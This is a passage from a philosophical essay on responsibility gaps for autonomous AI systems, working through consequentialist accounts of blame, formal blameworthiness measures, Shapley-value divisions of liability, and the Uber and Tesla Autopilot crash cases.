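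Williams's objection has some force for people who work at AI firms. An engineer might want to resign because she thinks the triage system is not ready, and her manager might tell her that a less careful engineer would replace her. If that is true, a consequentialist has to take it seriously. But the argument is convenient for the manager, and if every engineer accepted it, nobody would refuse to work on a dangerous product. A rule of refusing such work might have better results, especially if each refusal made others more likely. Williams would still say that better results are the wrong reason for her to resign.

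His objection is much less useful to a firm that wants to blame its software. Pedro has purposes of his own, and we can blame him for the killings. If the triage system is too simple an agent to blame, it is hard to see why its choices should count as someone else's project and relieve the firm of responsibility.

Sparrow's example of an agent in between was the child soldier, who acts too independently for commanders to control but does not understand enough to be fully responsible. Yet people do blame commanders who send children into battle, partly because the commanders can predict what will happen. Sparrow could reply that such a commander is to blame for using children, not for each killing the children commit. A consequentialist can accept this, because they can still condemn the commander's decision and have a strong reason to deter others from making it.

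### Release now or test first?

Suppose testing would let the firm find and remove the harmful pattern, so that the system's errors would kill two patients instead of an expected ten. Testing takes time, and some patients whom the system would have saved will die in the meantime. The firm should add the deaths from delay to the deaths from errors.

| Option | Expected deaths from the system's errors | Expected deaths from delay | Total |
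|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Test first, if delay costs 5 lives | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Test first, if delay costs 9 lives | 2 | 9 | 11 |

Testing prevents eight deaths from errors, so the firm should test if the delay would cause fewer deaths than that, such as five. If the delay would cause nine, the firm should release the system immediately.

The second result depends on giving equal weight to deaths from the system's errors and deaths from the delay. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. If we give deaths from the system's errors just 20% more weight, releasing now scores 10 × 1.2 = 12 and testing scores 2 × 1.2 + 9 = 11.4, so testing is better even when nine people die because of the delay. A consequentialist who rejects the extra weight has to accept that the firm should sometimes release a product it expects to kill more people than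 a tested version would.

The firm must also consider its other options. It might release the system now but have a senior nurse check every low rating. If the remaining errors would kill five patients and the slower queue would kill three more, the total would be eight deaths, fewer than ten or eleven. A firm that never considered this option could be careless even though it was right to prefer immediate release to testing. The firm also profits from an early release, so its estimate of the harm from delay deserves some suspicion.

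Now suppose that no such option exists, the estimates are honest, delay would lead to nine deaths, and the firm releases the system. Some patients die because of the system's errors. By the standard of expected results, the firm did nothing wrong, so on Hooker's view it is not blameworthy. Consequentialists who decide whom to blame by the effects of blame also have a reason not to blame the firm. If people blame developers for deaths from errors but never for deaths from delay, developers will test even when testing leads to more deaths. In this example, it would lead to one more.

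The firm should still watch for the harmful pattern, warn hospitals about it and withdraw the system if the pattern appears. Whether it should also compensate the families is a separate question.

### Two equally careful firms

Suppose two firms face this choice with the same evidence, take the same care and release their systems. One system learns nothing harmful, and its errors kill two patients. The other learns to treat a dangerous complaint as minor, and its errors kill 82. Most people would probably judge the second firm more harshly, although the firms differed only in luck. Philosophers call this problem moral luck.

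If we judge acts by their actual results, the first firm acted rightly and the second wrongly, since testing would have led to about 11 deaths instead of 82. If we judge them by their expected results, both acted rightly. Neither standard implies that the second firm is more blameworthy. A consequentialist who judges acts by their actual results can treat the second firm's act as blameless wrongdoing, like Alice's purchase of the bus ticket.

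The second firm still deserves a closer look, because bad results are evidence of carelessness. Suppose there are 100 careful firms and 100 careless ones, and the chance of a disaster is 10% for a careful firm and 30% for a careless one. We should expect ten disasters among the careful firms and thirty among the careless, so three-quarters of disasters will come from careless firms. This justifies an investigation, but if it shows that the firm was as careful as its luckier rival, the disaster is no longer evidence against it.

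Luck may also affect what a firm should do afterwards. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. He thought the driver would feel what he called agent-regret, which a bystander would not. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), uses the example to argue that the driver also owes the child's family an answer. The driver should acknowledge his part in the death, explain what happened and assure them that he took care. If he shrugged and called it bad luck, they could reasonably blame him for that.

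A consequentialist can agree without thinking that luck made the driver a worse person. An explanation helps the family, and one from the triage firm may also help other hospitals recognise the same fault. The firm whose system killed 82 patients has far more to explain, and many more families to answer to.

### Carelessness is still carelessness

The release-or-test example shows that there may be nobody to blame for a death even when someone could foresee that deaths would occur. It doesn't show that autonomy is the reason, because a vaccine that causes a few fatal reactions can raise the same problem without being autonomous.

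Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as existing only if it would be unjust to blame anyone for what an autonomous system did, and the system's autonomy is the reason. Some philosophers would add that people must want to hold someone responsible, but he treats this condition as optional.

Königs argues that autonomy cannot excuse carelessness or malice. He imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle. Once she sends it out, she cannot control it or predict precisely what it will do, and she makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks. The vehicle makes a mistake and injures bystanders. She is plainly responsible, because she should have taken more care. She would be even more clearly to blame if she had known the risk was high, or had wanted the vehicle to hurt people.

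Anyone who believes in responsibility gaps must therefore either say that autonomy excuses even the negligent engineer, which hardly anyone believes, or accept that gaps arise only when people act with due care. In the second case, they need to explain what autonomy excuses by giving an example of conduct that would be blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to cause harm, but is blameless because the machine was autonomous. Königs allows that such cases may exist, but he thinks nobody has properly specified them.

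Matthias's comparison of programs and neural networks suggests one possible example. If a firm could have found a fatal error by reading its own code and didn't bother, it was careless. If the same error is in a neural network that nobody can read, the firm may be blameless for not finding it by inspection. But due care might require the firm to test the network more thoroughly or use a simpler program. So the example works only if the firm had good reason to use a neural network and tested it as well as anyone could reasonably expect.

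Königs then asks why responsibility gaps would be a problem if they did exist. Many philosophers worry that developers would have less reason to be careful. Sparrow thought that if nobody could identify those responsible for war crimes, nobody would be prosecuted, with disastrous effects on how people fight wars. Königs considers separately whether developers might stop fearing blame, having to pay for the damage, or punishment, and he gives the same answer each time. Gaps do not cover careless or malicious people, so it is still just to blame them, make them pay and punish them, and these are the people society most needs to deter.

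He adds that even if autonomy did make careless people blameless, it might still be just to make them pay for the harm they caused, and it might be justifiable to punish careless conduct in order to discourage it. Blaming them, however, would be unjust almost by definition, because they would not be blameworthy.

This is a good answer if investigators can tell who was careless. Königs admits that this may be especially difficult with AI, because the technology is new and unpredictable and it is unclear how much care developers should take. He regards this as a problem of knowledge, and so not a true responsibility gap. But a consequentialist should worry about it just as much, because it can have the same effect on what firms do. Suppose that skipping tests saves a firm $5 million but is certain to cause a death, and that the penalty for causing a death through carelessness is $20 million.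 If investigators can prove carelessness half the time, the expected penalty is $10 million, and the firm saves money by testing. If they can prove it only one time in ten, the expected penalty is $2 million, and a firm that cares only about money will skip the tests. Requiring developers to keep records of their testing might do more to prevent this than settling whether responsibility gaps exist.

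### Can a gap exist without being a problem?

Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies that Königs's position makes no sense. A hurricane far out at sea that bothers nobody is not a calamity, because part of what "calamity" means is that people suffer. Champagne thinks the meaning of "responsibility gap" also includes something bad. Responsibility is good because it helps people to discourage harm, so anyone who admits that there is a gap in it has already admitted that there is a problem.

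Königs had anticipated this argument. He wrote that if a gap must by definition be a problem, he would say that there are no responsibility gaps. Champagne says he would welcome that change as progress. But the change would not settle the practical question of whether it is bad that nobody is to blame when a careful developer's system kills someone.

Champagne's second and more important argument is that Königs has not taken autonomy seriously enough. If a robot is truly autonomous, he argues, its makers cannot "foresee and limit" what it does, and once they have released it, there is no causal link between their decisions and its actions. If such a robot spontaneously murdered people, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it.

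The claim that there is no causal link is hard to accept. The triage system could not have sent the patient home if the firm had not released it, so the release easily meets Porter and colleagues' test for a cause. Champagne also accepts that training makes some behaviour more likely. He writes that an AI elevator will tend to produce short waits and an AI soldier will tend to pick correct targets. That is enough for a consequentialist to hold the developer responsible, because a developer who can change the probabilities can be more or less careful about them.

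Champagne's practical advice is close to the consequentialist's. He suggests that people should either not release autonomous robots or demand that whoever releases them answer for the results, and he insists that any pressure on developers must come before the release. In an earlier paper, *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. This might make that person more careful about approving the robot. It would do less good if the person had no power to delay the robot's use, or if an army could always find someone willing to accept responsibility.

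Huzeyfe Demirtas defends a position close to Königs's. In his 2023 dissertation, which Champagne quotes, Demirtas compares using AI in war to shooting an arrow. He holds that a soldier who takes all reasonable precautions is not responsible if her arrow accidentally kills someone, and that the same is true if she uses an AI system instead. In a 2025 paper, he argues that responsibility gaps exist but are neither new nor a reason against using AI.

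Champagne objects that an arrow can only go wrong by malfunctioning, whereas an autonomous system can do harm while working as its makers intended. He instead compares such a system to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys that choose where to go. Nobody would give that gun to a police officer, probably because the bullets are unreliable. If they hit the right person more often than ordinary bullets and killed fewer bystanders, the police would have a strong reason to use them.

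### What victims and their families want

Some philosophers think a responsibility gap would be bad even if it had no effect on how carefully developers behave. John Danaher calls his version a retribution gap. People want to see someone punished when a robot causes harm, but there may be nobody who deserves punishment. Danaher doesn't think people deserve retribution for mere negligence, so Königs's negligent engineer would not fill this gap. Danaher worries that people will lose trust in the legal system if it keeps disappointing them.

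Königs is sceptical about retribution and does not think society should cater to the desire for it. He finds it odd to wish that more people were blameworthy just so that others have someone to blame. A consequentialist can take the effects of this desire seriously without sharing it. If patients' families lose faith in the courts, or hospital managers offer them an innocent nurse to blame, people suffer. Whether this would happen is an empirical question, and an open investigation followed by penalties for anyone who was careless might satisfy most families.

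Sparrow objects to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of respect. He thinks an army owes it to its enemies to make someone answerable for the decision to kill them, and that failing to do so treats them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He considers this accountability a requirement of fighting a just war, so an army could violate it even if its robots killed fewer civilians than its soldiers would.

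Königs replies that an autonomous weapon can obey the usual rules of just war whether or not anyone is responsible for what it does. It can spare civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and use the least harmful means available. He thinks saving even one life matters more than sending a message of respect. What counts as disrespectful also depends partly on convention, as Sparrow accepts, and armies can show respect in other ways, above all by trying not to kill civilians. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, also reject Sparrow's argument, because they see no real difference in respect between autonomous weapons and weapons people already accept.

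These replies are convincing if respect is one good among others, but Sparrow thinks it is a condition of fighting justly. Comparing how many people each weapon kills will therefore persuade a consequentialist but not someone who agrees with Sparrow. Relatives' need for an explanation is still a reason to make sure that armies can give one.

Kiener thinks that usually too many people owe victims an answer. He holds that people must answer for a harm if they contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. After a crash involving an automated car, this may include its software engineers, testers, interface designers and owner, as well as regulators. He calls this an "abundance" of responsibility. It isn't practical to demand answers from everyone, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. *Uncovering the gap* (2025)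 likewise traces the apparent responsibility gap to the number of people involved or to the agency of groups.

Kiener's argument doesn't show that anyone is blameworthy, since answering for a harm may only mean explaining it. He accepts this and asks why we would need blame as well, unless the explanations reveal that someone was at fault. Whether we need blame depends on how it affects people's behavior. Engineers may be more honest about mistakes if they only have to explain them, but a firm that only has to explain the harms it causes may decide that testing is too expensive.

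### From blame to control

Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), suggest that the debate has made little progress because its participants start from different theories of responsibility. Some think the facts about who is responsible determine whom we should hold responsible. They look for control and knowledge, and may find a responsibility gap because nobody had enough of either. Others start from our practices of holding people responsible, and think these can change as technology does. Oimann and Tollon found no author who held this second view and also believed in responsibility gaps. Moral influence theorists also start from practices, and would change them if different ones had better effects.

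In *Artificial agents*, Herman Veluwenkamp and Frank Hindriks (2024) want to drop the idea of a responsibility gap, which they define as a case in which blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So blame cannot be both fitting and impossible, and there are no responsibility gaps. This does not refute Königs, whose definition does not require blame to be fitting. But it is a problem for Champagne, because if a gap means that blame is missing where it ought to be, gaps may be impossible rather than bad.

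They think people believe in responsibility gaps because of two mistakes. One is to assume that someone must be to blame whenever something terrible happens, although it may have been an accident. The other is to look only at whoever was directly involved. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash by the time it happens, but he is to blame for getting into the car. Similarly, the engineers of a self-driving car may be indirectly to blame for a crash years later and far away if they designed the car negligently.

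Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would rather talk about control gaps. A machine that cannot respond to moral reasons should at least behave as if it could, to whatever degree its work requires. A control gap exists if the control the machine has falls short of this and so exposes people to an unacceptable risk. Its designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close the gap. They can engineer the machine to be safer, keep it under meaningful human control or regulate its use. In principle they could also make it a moral agent.

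This shifts attention from blame to task responsibility. That suits a consequentialist well, because regulators can require another test without settling who would deserve blame for a death.

It still leaves the question of which risks are acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say this depends on context, and the release-or-test example shows how. In both versions, the untested triage system's errors are expected to cause ten deaths. A consequentialist would call that risk unacceptable if delay causes five deaths and acceptable if it causes nine, provided there is no better option.

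They also suggest that the standard may be stricter for machines than for people, because we forgive some flaws as part of being human. A consequentialist will want to know what harm the stricter standard would do. In the hospital example, the system would cut the number of patients wrongly sent home from ten in every 10,000 to six. A regulator who insisted on five would keep the system out, and four more patients in every 10,000 would go home when they needed urgent care. That could be justified if the rule quickly led the firm to build a system that made only two such errors, but if the firm gave up instead, the hospital would go on making ten.

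## How is responsibility divided among many developers and users?

Many people contributed to the triage death. Engineers chose the training data, a manager approved the release, the hospital bought and configured the system, and a nurse accepted its rating. Each can blame the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, a term that Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, credit to Dennis Thompson. It arises when a group is clearly responsible for an outcome but it is hard to say how responsible each member is. Kiener thinks all these people may owe the family an explanation. That doesn't settle which of them should have acted differently, whom to blame, or how much each should pay.

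### Why equal shares mislead

One simple solution is to divide the outcome equally among the people who produced it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) called this the Share-of-the-Total View and listed it first among his "five mistakes in moral mathematics". In his example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people are just enough to save them by standing on a platform to raise a lift. A fifth person can either join the four or go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own. She should save the ten, because they will die if she doesn't, whereas the four will save the miners without her. But the Share-of-the-Total View implies that she should join the four, because her equal share of the rescue would be 20 lives.

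Equal shares can also make a contribution look too small. Suppose only four people are available, including her, and she could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the mine rescue would be 25 lives, so she seems to do more good by leaving. But if she leaves, all hundred miners die, whereas only the fifty people elsewhere die if she stays.

Parfit proposes instead that she compare everything that will happen under each option. Counted this way, each of the four rescuers in the second case saves a hundred lives, with the help of the others. These contributions add up to 400 lives, although there are only a hundred miners. This is no objection, because she is deciding what to do and does not need to divide up the credit.

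The same goes for an engineer deciding where to work. If a safety team would catch every serious fault without her, her joining it would do little good, even if her share of its achievements looks impressive.

### When nobody makes a difference alone

Comparing the effects of single acts seems to fail when several people each do enough to cause a harm on their own. In another of Parfit's examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway.

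Software can fail in the same way. Suppose the triage firm sets a threshold wrongly, so the system rates a dangerous complaint as minor. The hospital independently misconfigures its records, so the system never receives the patient's blood pressure, and this mistake would have produced a minor rating on its own. The firm and the hospital can each say that their own mistake made no difference to this patient. Developers make a similar excuse when they say that someone else would build a dangerous system anyway.

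In 1984 Parfit thought it was a mistake to consider only the effects of each act by itself. He held that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter could have saved him by acting differently, but together they kill him. To exclude bystanders, Parfit counted only the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The man would also have lived if both shooters and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire is not one of his killers because the smallest such group is the two shooters.

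Parfit (1988) later changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that consequentialists never need to appeal to the effects of sets of acts. They can instead appeal to the expected effects of each act. If there is any chance that the other person will not shoot, holding fire might save the man and cannot make things worse. If the two agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong in agreeing, because that made the other more likely to shoot. Parfit still thought that the two shooters together acted wrongly in one sense, because together they could have produced a better outcome. But he thought that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame.

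This is enough for the two software mistakes. When the firm set its threshold, it did not know that this hospital would misconfigure its records. If one hospital in ten does so, setting the threshold carefully would still protect patients in the other nine. The firm therefore did wrong by the standard of expected results, even though doing so would not have saved this patient.

The hard case is when each person is certain that the others will cause the harm regardless. Parfit suggested looking at people's motives, some of which deserve blame. Philosophers still disagree about whether his original view was right. According to Petersson's *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Frank Jackson denies that consequentialists need to consider sets of acts. Ben Eggleston thinks they should, but argues that Parfit's version gives moral weight to merely taking part, which is hard to reconcile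 with Parfit's reasons for rejecting equal shares.

Parfit never withdrew his warning that it is a mistake to ignore tiny chances when the stakes are very high or when people take the chance very often. A nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million daily risk of catastrophe from a single component, because a reactor has many components and runs for many days. Similarly, a fault in medical software that kills one patient in a million will kill about a hundred if hospitals use the software on a hundred million patients.

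He also thought it a mistake to ignore effects that are too small for anyone to notice. Suppose a thousand people each have a pint of water, and a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert. If everyone pours their water into a shared cart, each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Nobody could notice this amount, but together the pints relieve a great deal of suffering. The users of an AI system can do harm in the same way. If the triage system keeps learning from hospital records, every nurse who accepts a low rating without checking it may make the system very slightly more likely to repeat the error. No one nurse has a noticeable effect, but thousands of unchecked ratings could teach the system that a dangerous complaint is minor.

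### A formula for blameworthiness

Computer scientists have tried to turn this kind of comparison into a measure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start with how much an act raised the probability of a bad outcome compared with some alternative. They call this difference δ, and set it to zero if the act did not raise the probability. They then reduce it if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

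degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

If the alternative would have had a lower cost, the extra cost is zero. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. It determines how much costs matter, and a large N makes them almost irrelevant. If the agent had several alternatives, the degree of blameworthiness is the highest value calculated for any of them.

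The discount explains why we would not blame Bob for letting Tom die if Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life. Saving Tom would have made a great difference, but its cost is close to N, so Bob's degree of blame is close to zero.

Suppose the chance of a wrongful death in the triage system's first year at a hospital depends on how careful the developer and the hospital are (the figures are invented).

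| | Hospital careful | Hospital careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer careful | 1% | 3% |
| Developer careless | 4% | 20% |

Both are careless. If the developer had been careful, the risk would have been 3% instead of 20%, so δ is 0.17. If testing would have cost the developer 2 units more and N is 10, its degree of blameworthiness is 0.17 × (10 − 2)/10 = 0.136. If N is 100, it is 0.17 × 98/100, or about 0.167. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

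The calculation assumes that the developer knew the hospital would be careless. If the developer thought there was an even chance of this, its own carelessness added an expected 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 17 = 10 points. If it was 90% confident that the hospital would be careful, the figure falls to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 17 = 4.4 points. If that confidence was unreasonable, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow us to use the probabilities the developer should have had, such as those it would have formed after visiting a few hospitals.

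This measure applies to one outcome at a time, so a consequentialist should not mistake it for an overall verdict. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy, in this sense, for the one death. Likewise, a firm that was right to release its system without further testing would still be somewhat blameworthy for the deaths from errors.

### Dividing 19 points between two careless parties

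The hospital's carelessness added 16 points, since the risk would have been 4% if only the hospital had been careful. The two contributions add up to 33 points, but the risk would have fallen by only 19 if both had been careful. The sum is larger because carelessness on one side is much more dangerous when the other side is careless too, so most of the 33 points are the same risk counted twice, once for each party.

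The measure has the opposite problem with overfishing. Suppose a hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects the others to overfish and thinks his own restraint would make almost no difference, so they all overfish. Each fisherman's degree of blameworthiness is close to zero, although the group destroyed its own livelihood.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the blameworthiness of the group, which they judge by how much its members could have reduced the probability of the outcome by coordinating, and how hard that would have been. The fishermen as a group are hardly blameworthy if coordination was almost impossible, perhaps because they have no common language, but very blameworthy if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished.

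The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation, can be used to divide the group's blame among its members. If the careless parties became careful one at a time, each would reduce the risk by some amount. That amount can depend on the order in which they change, so each party's share of the blame is its average reduction over every possible order.

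| Order | Developer's reduction | Hospital's reduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer first | 20 − 3 = 17 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 19 |
| Hospital first | 4 − 1 = 3 | 20 − 4 = 16 | 19 |
| Average | 10 | 9 | 19 |

Ignoring costs, the developer's share is 10 points and the hospital's is 9. The general formula weights an agent's contribution to a group of g agents (including itself), out of n in total, by (g − 1)! × (n − g)! / n!. With two agents, each weight is one half, which gives the simple average above.

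Friedenberg and Halpern justify this method with three requirements. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group. They must not depend on what the agents are called. And if an agent contributes at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one situation as in another, the agent's share must be at least as large in the first situation as in the second. The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

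They illustrate the method with a committee of seven that rejects a bill, although everyone agrees it should have passed. Five members voted no, each for private reasons such as their constituents' opinions. One of them would have found it hard to change her vote, and her blameworthiness is 0.073. For another, who holds the same beliefs but could have switched more easily, it is 0.120. Even a member who voted yes gets 0.022, because she could have helped pressure the others. An engineer who did her own work properly but never objected to her colleagues' carelessness might similarly bear some blame.

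The philosopher David Cooper did not accept that a group's blame divides neatly among its members. He compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount in each.

Shapley shares also depend on whom we count as a separate party. Suppose the hospital is careful only if its purchasing manager and its nurses are both careful, and we count the manager and the nurses as two parties. The developer's share rises from 10 points to about 12.3, and the hospital's total falls from 9 to about 6.7, although nobody has behaved differently. If such shares determined who paid, organisations would have a reason to divide decisions among subsidiaries and contractors.

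### What if each expects the other to do the harm?

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) imagines a highly trained firing squad. Each member knows that the others will shoot, so no member believes that his own shot changes the prisoner's chance of dying. If responsibility requires raising the probability of the outcome, then nobody is responsible for the death, which Beckers finds unacceptable.

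He adds a second test, which applies once people have made the bad outcome as unlikely as they can. Among acts that leave it equally likely, they should choose the one that is least likely to cause it. A member of the squad who shoots fails the second test and is responsible, because he could have refused without making the prisoner's death any more likely. Beckers also requires that the person's act actually caused the outcome. If one assassin's bullet kills the victim and a slower assassin's bullet misses him as he falls, only the first assassin is responsible for the death, though the second still did something blameworthy.

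The order of the two tests matters. In another of Beckers's examples, an assassin can make a bomb certain to explode by turning on a switch. If he leaves it off, the chance of an explosion is 60%. Because of how the detonators work, turning on the switch makes it less likely that his own choice will cause the explosion. If his only duty were to avoid being a cause, he should turn the switch on, even though this makes the explosion certain. Beckers measures how responsible someone is by adding the increase in the probability of the outcome to a weighted increase in the probability of causing it.

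Act-consequentialists have no direct reason to accept the second test. If the prisoner will die anyway, a man who refuses to shoot avoids taking part in the killing but saves nobody. They do have an indirect reason, because if people could avoid blame by pointing out that everyone else was doing the same thing, blame would have no effect on the harms that large groups cause. Criticising every developer that skips safety testing might lead them all to start, even if each was right to think that its own testing would have changed nothing.

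Another response is to blame whoever created a situation in which nobody could be held to account. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories that each have 20 kg of a pollutant, when 15 kg will kill all the fish in a river. A factory counts as responsible for the fish dying if it could have guaranteed their survival whatever the other did. If the factories decide at the same time, neither can guarantee this. If factory B decides second and knows that A has held back, B can save the fish, and is responsible if it doesn't. If A dumps its pollutant first, neither factory is responsible for the deaths, because neither could have guaranteed the fish's survival, but A is responsible for creating that situation. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They prove that when people act one after another, once each, somebody is always responsible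 at some level.

Although a guarantee is a demanding standard in medicine, where no precaution rules out every death, the idea applies to a hospital director who buys the triage system and never assigns anyone to review its low ratings. The director is responsible for leaving that duty unassigned, so no nurse has failed in it.

### Which number should we use?

We now have several numbers for the developer's contribution. Suppose a wrongful death counts as a loss of $10 million and proper testing would cost the developer $1.2 million.

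If the developer is deciding whether to test and knows the hospital will be careless, it should use 17 points. Testing would prevent an expected loss of 0.17 × $10 million = $1.7 million, which is more than the testing costs. The Shapley share of 10 points would give $1 million and wrongly suggest that testing isn't worthwhile. Using that share would repeat the mistake of the rescuer who leaves the miners to die because her share is only 25 lives.

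If the hospital is going to be careful, testing lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points, which is worth $300,000, and the developer has better uses for the money. The developer might also be able to change what the hospital does. Parfit pointed out that someone may make the best choice given what others do and still have failed to persuade them to do something better. If $200,000 of training would make the hospital's staff careful, it would prevent an expected loss of $1.6 million, and the developer should probably pay for that first.

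The developer's blame depends on what it could reasonably have expected when it decided not to test. The figure is 17 if it should have known that the hospital would be careless, and 4.4 if it had good reason to be 90% confident that the hospital would be careful. The developer's blame and the hospital's do not have to add up to a fixed total. Both of Parfit's shooters can be as blameworthy as a lone murderer, and blaming one of them more is no reason to blame the other less. A moral influence theorist would also want to know how each party would respond to blame, which none of these formulas measures.

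The shares of a bill must add up to the total, so the Shapley value is more useful for dividing one. If the careless parties owe a family $10 million, the developer would pay 10/19 of it, about $5.3 million, and the hospital about $4.7 million. But a fair division may not make anyone more careful. When both are careless, the chance of a death is 20%, so the developer expects to pay 0.2 × $5.3 million, or about $1.05 million. If a careful developer would pay nothing, testing saves the developer about $1.05 million but costs $1.2 million. A developer that cares only about money will not test, although testing would prevent $1.7 million of expected harm. To make testing worth the money, a court or regulator would have to charge the developer more than its share of the damage.

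### One patient or a million

A developer and a user may also disagree about which risks are worth taking. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes a "moral proxy problem". If an AI system is not a moral agent, it makes decisions on behalf of people, but it is often unclear which people. It might act for the person who would otherwise have made the decision, such as a driver or nurse, or for someone who controls many such systems at once, such as a developer or regulator.

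In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise will save nobody. Choosing the second would save more lives on average (1.5 rather than 1), but Thoma thinks many people would still choose the first, and that doing so would be neither irrational nor immoral.

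Suppose a developer has to choose a policy for a hundred such cases. Always choosing the certain rescue saves exactly a hundred people. Always choosing the gamble saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than a hundred is below 0.5%. Caution seemed reasonable in a single case, but as a policy it would let about fifty more people die on average. Thoma concludes that a system acting for its developer should maximise expected value, while one that acts for individual users should sometimes be more cautious.

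She makes clear that the argument depends on the cases being independent. But copies of the same software may all make the same mistake. If every rescue centre relies on the same faulty estimate of what teams can achieve at the second kind of accident, they may all fail together. In the extreme case, a hundred gambles become one big gamble, with a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The average is still 150, but doing better is no longer nearly certain. A developer setting policy for a million patients can ignore bad luck that affects patients separately, but not the chance of a fault that affects them all.

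Someone who always maximises expected value will see little problem here, because the gamble is better on average even for a single rescue. The problem is more serious for those who think individuals may reasonably be cautious. The problem also makes shared responsibility harder to defend. If a nurse would reasonably have chosen the safe option, it seems unfair to blame her when the system's gamble fails, since she did not choose its policy and may not have known about it.

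Letting users choose their own settings would give them more control, but it can produce worse results. Thoma cites Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller's argument that owners of self-driving cars might each choose a setting that favours their own safety, even though they would all prefer that everyone chose a more altruistic one.

### Two crashes

A fatal crash in Arizona shows how unevenly the law can divide responsibility between a person and a company. In March 2018, a test car that Uber was operating in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over when necessary, but she had been looking at her phone. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors in another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023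 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) investigated the crash and named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as its probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

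In the second case, a jury divided the responsibility. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes how George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019, at about 62 mph, while bent down looking for a phone he had dropped. The car, which had the Autopilot driver-assistance system, hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both were standing beside the SUV. In August 2025, jurors in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible, which leaves 67% for McGee. They awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total.

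Tesla asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in the summer of 2026.

Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict against Tesla or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would reduce them to about $128 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages are for wrongdoing, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, and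 that the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

A consequentialist would give that last point little weight, because McGee's larger percentage doesn't measure how many future crashes a penalty on Tesla would prevent. McGee was driving one car, while Tesla designs the software and warnings for many, so Tesla may be able to prevent far more crashes than he can, even though it is only 33% responsible for this one. As in the testing example, making a company pay only its share of the compensation can also leave it with too little reason to be careful.

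This doesn't show that $200 million is the right amount. The Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. If those features would save many lives, that is a good reason to require them. But if large awards led carmakers to withdraw driver-assistance systems that prevent more crashes than they cause, more people would die.

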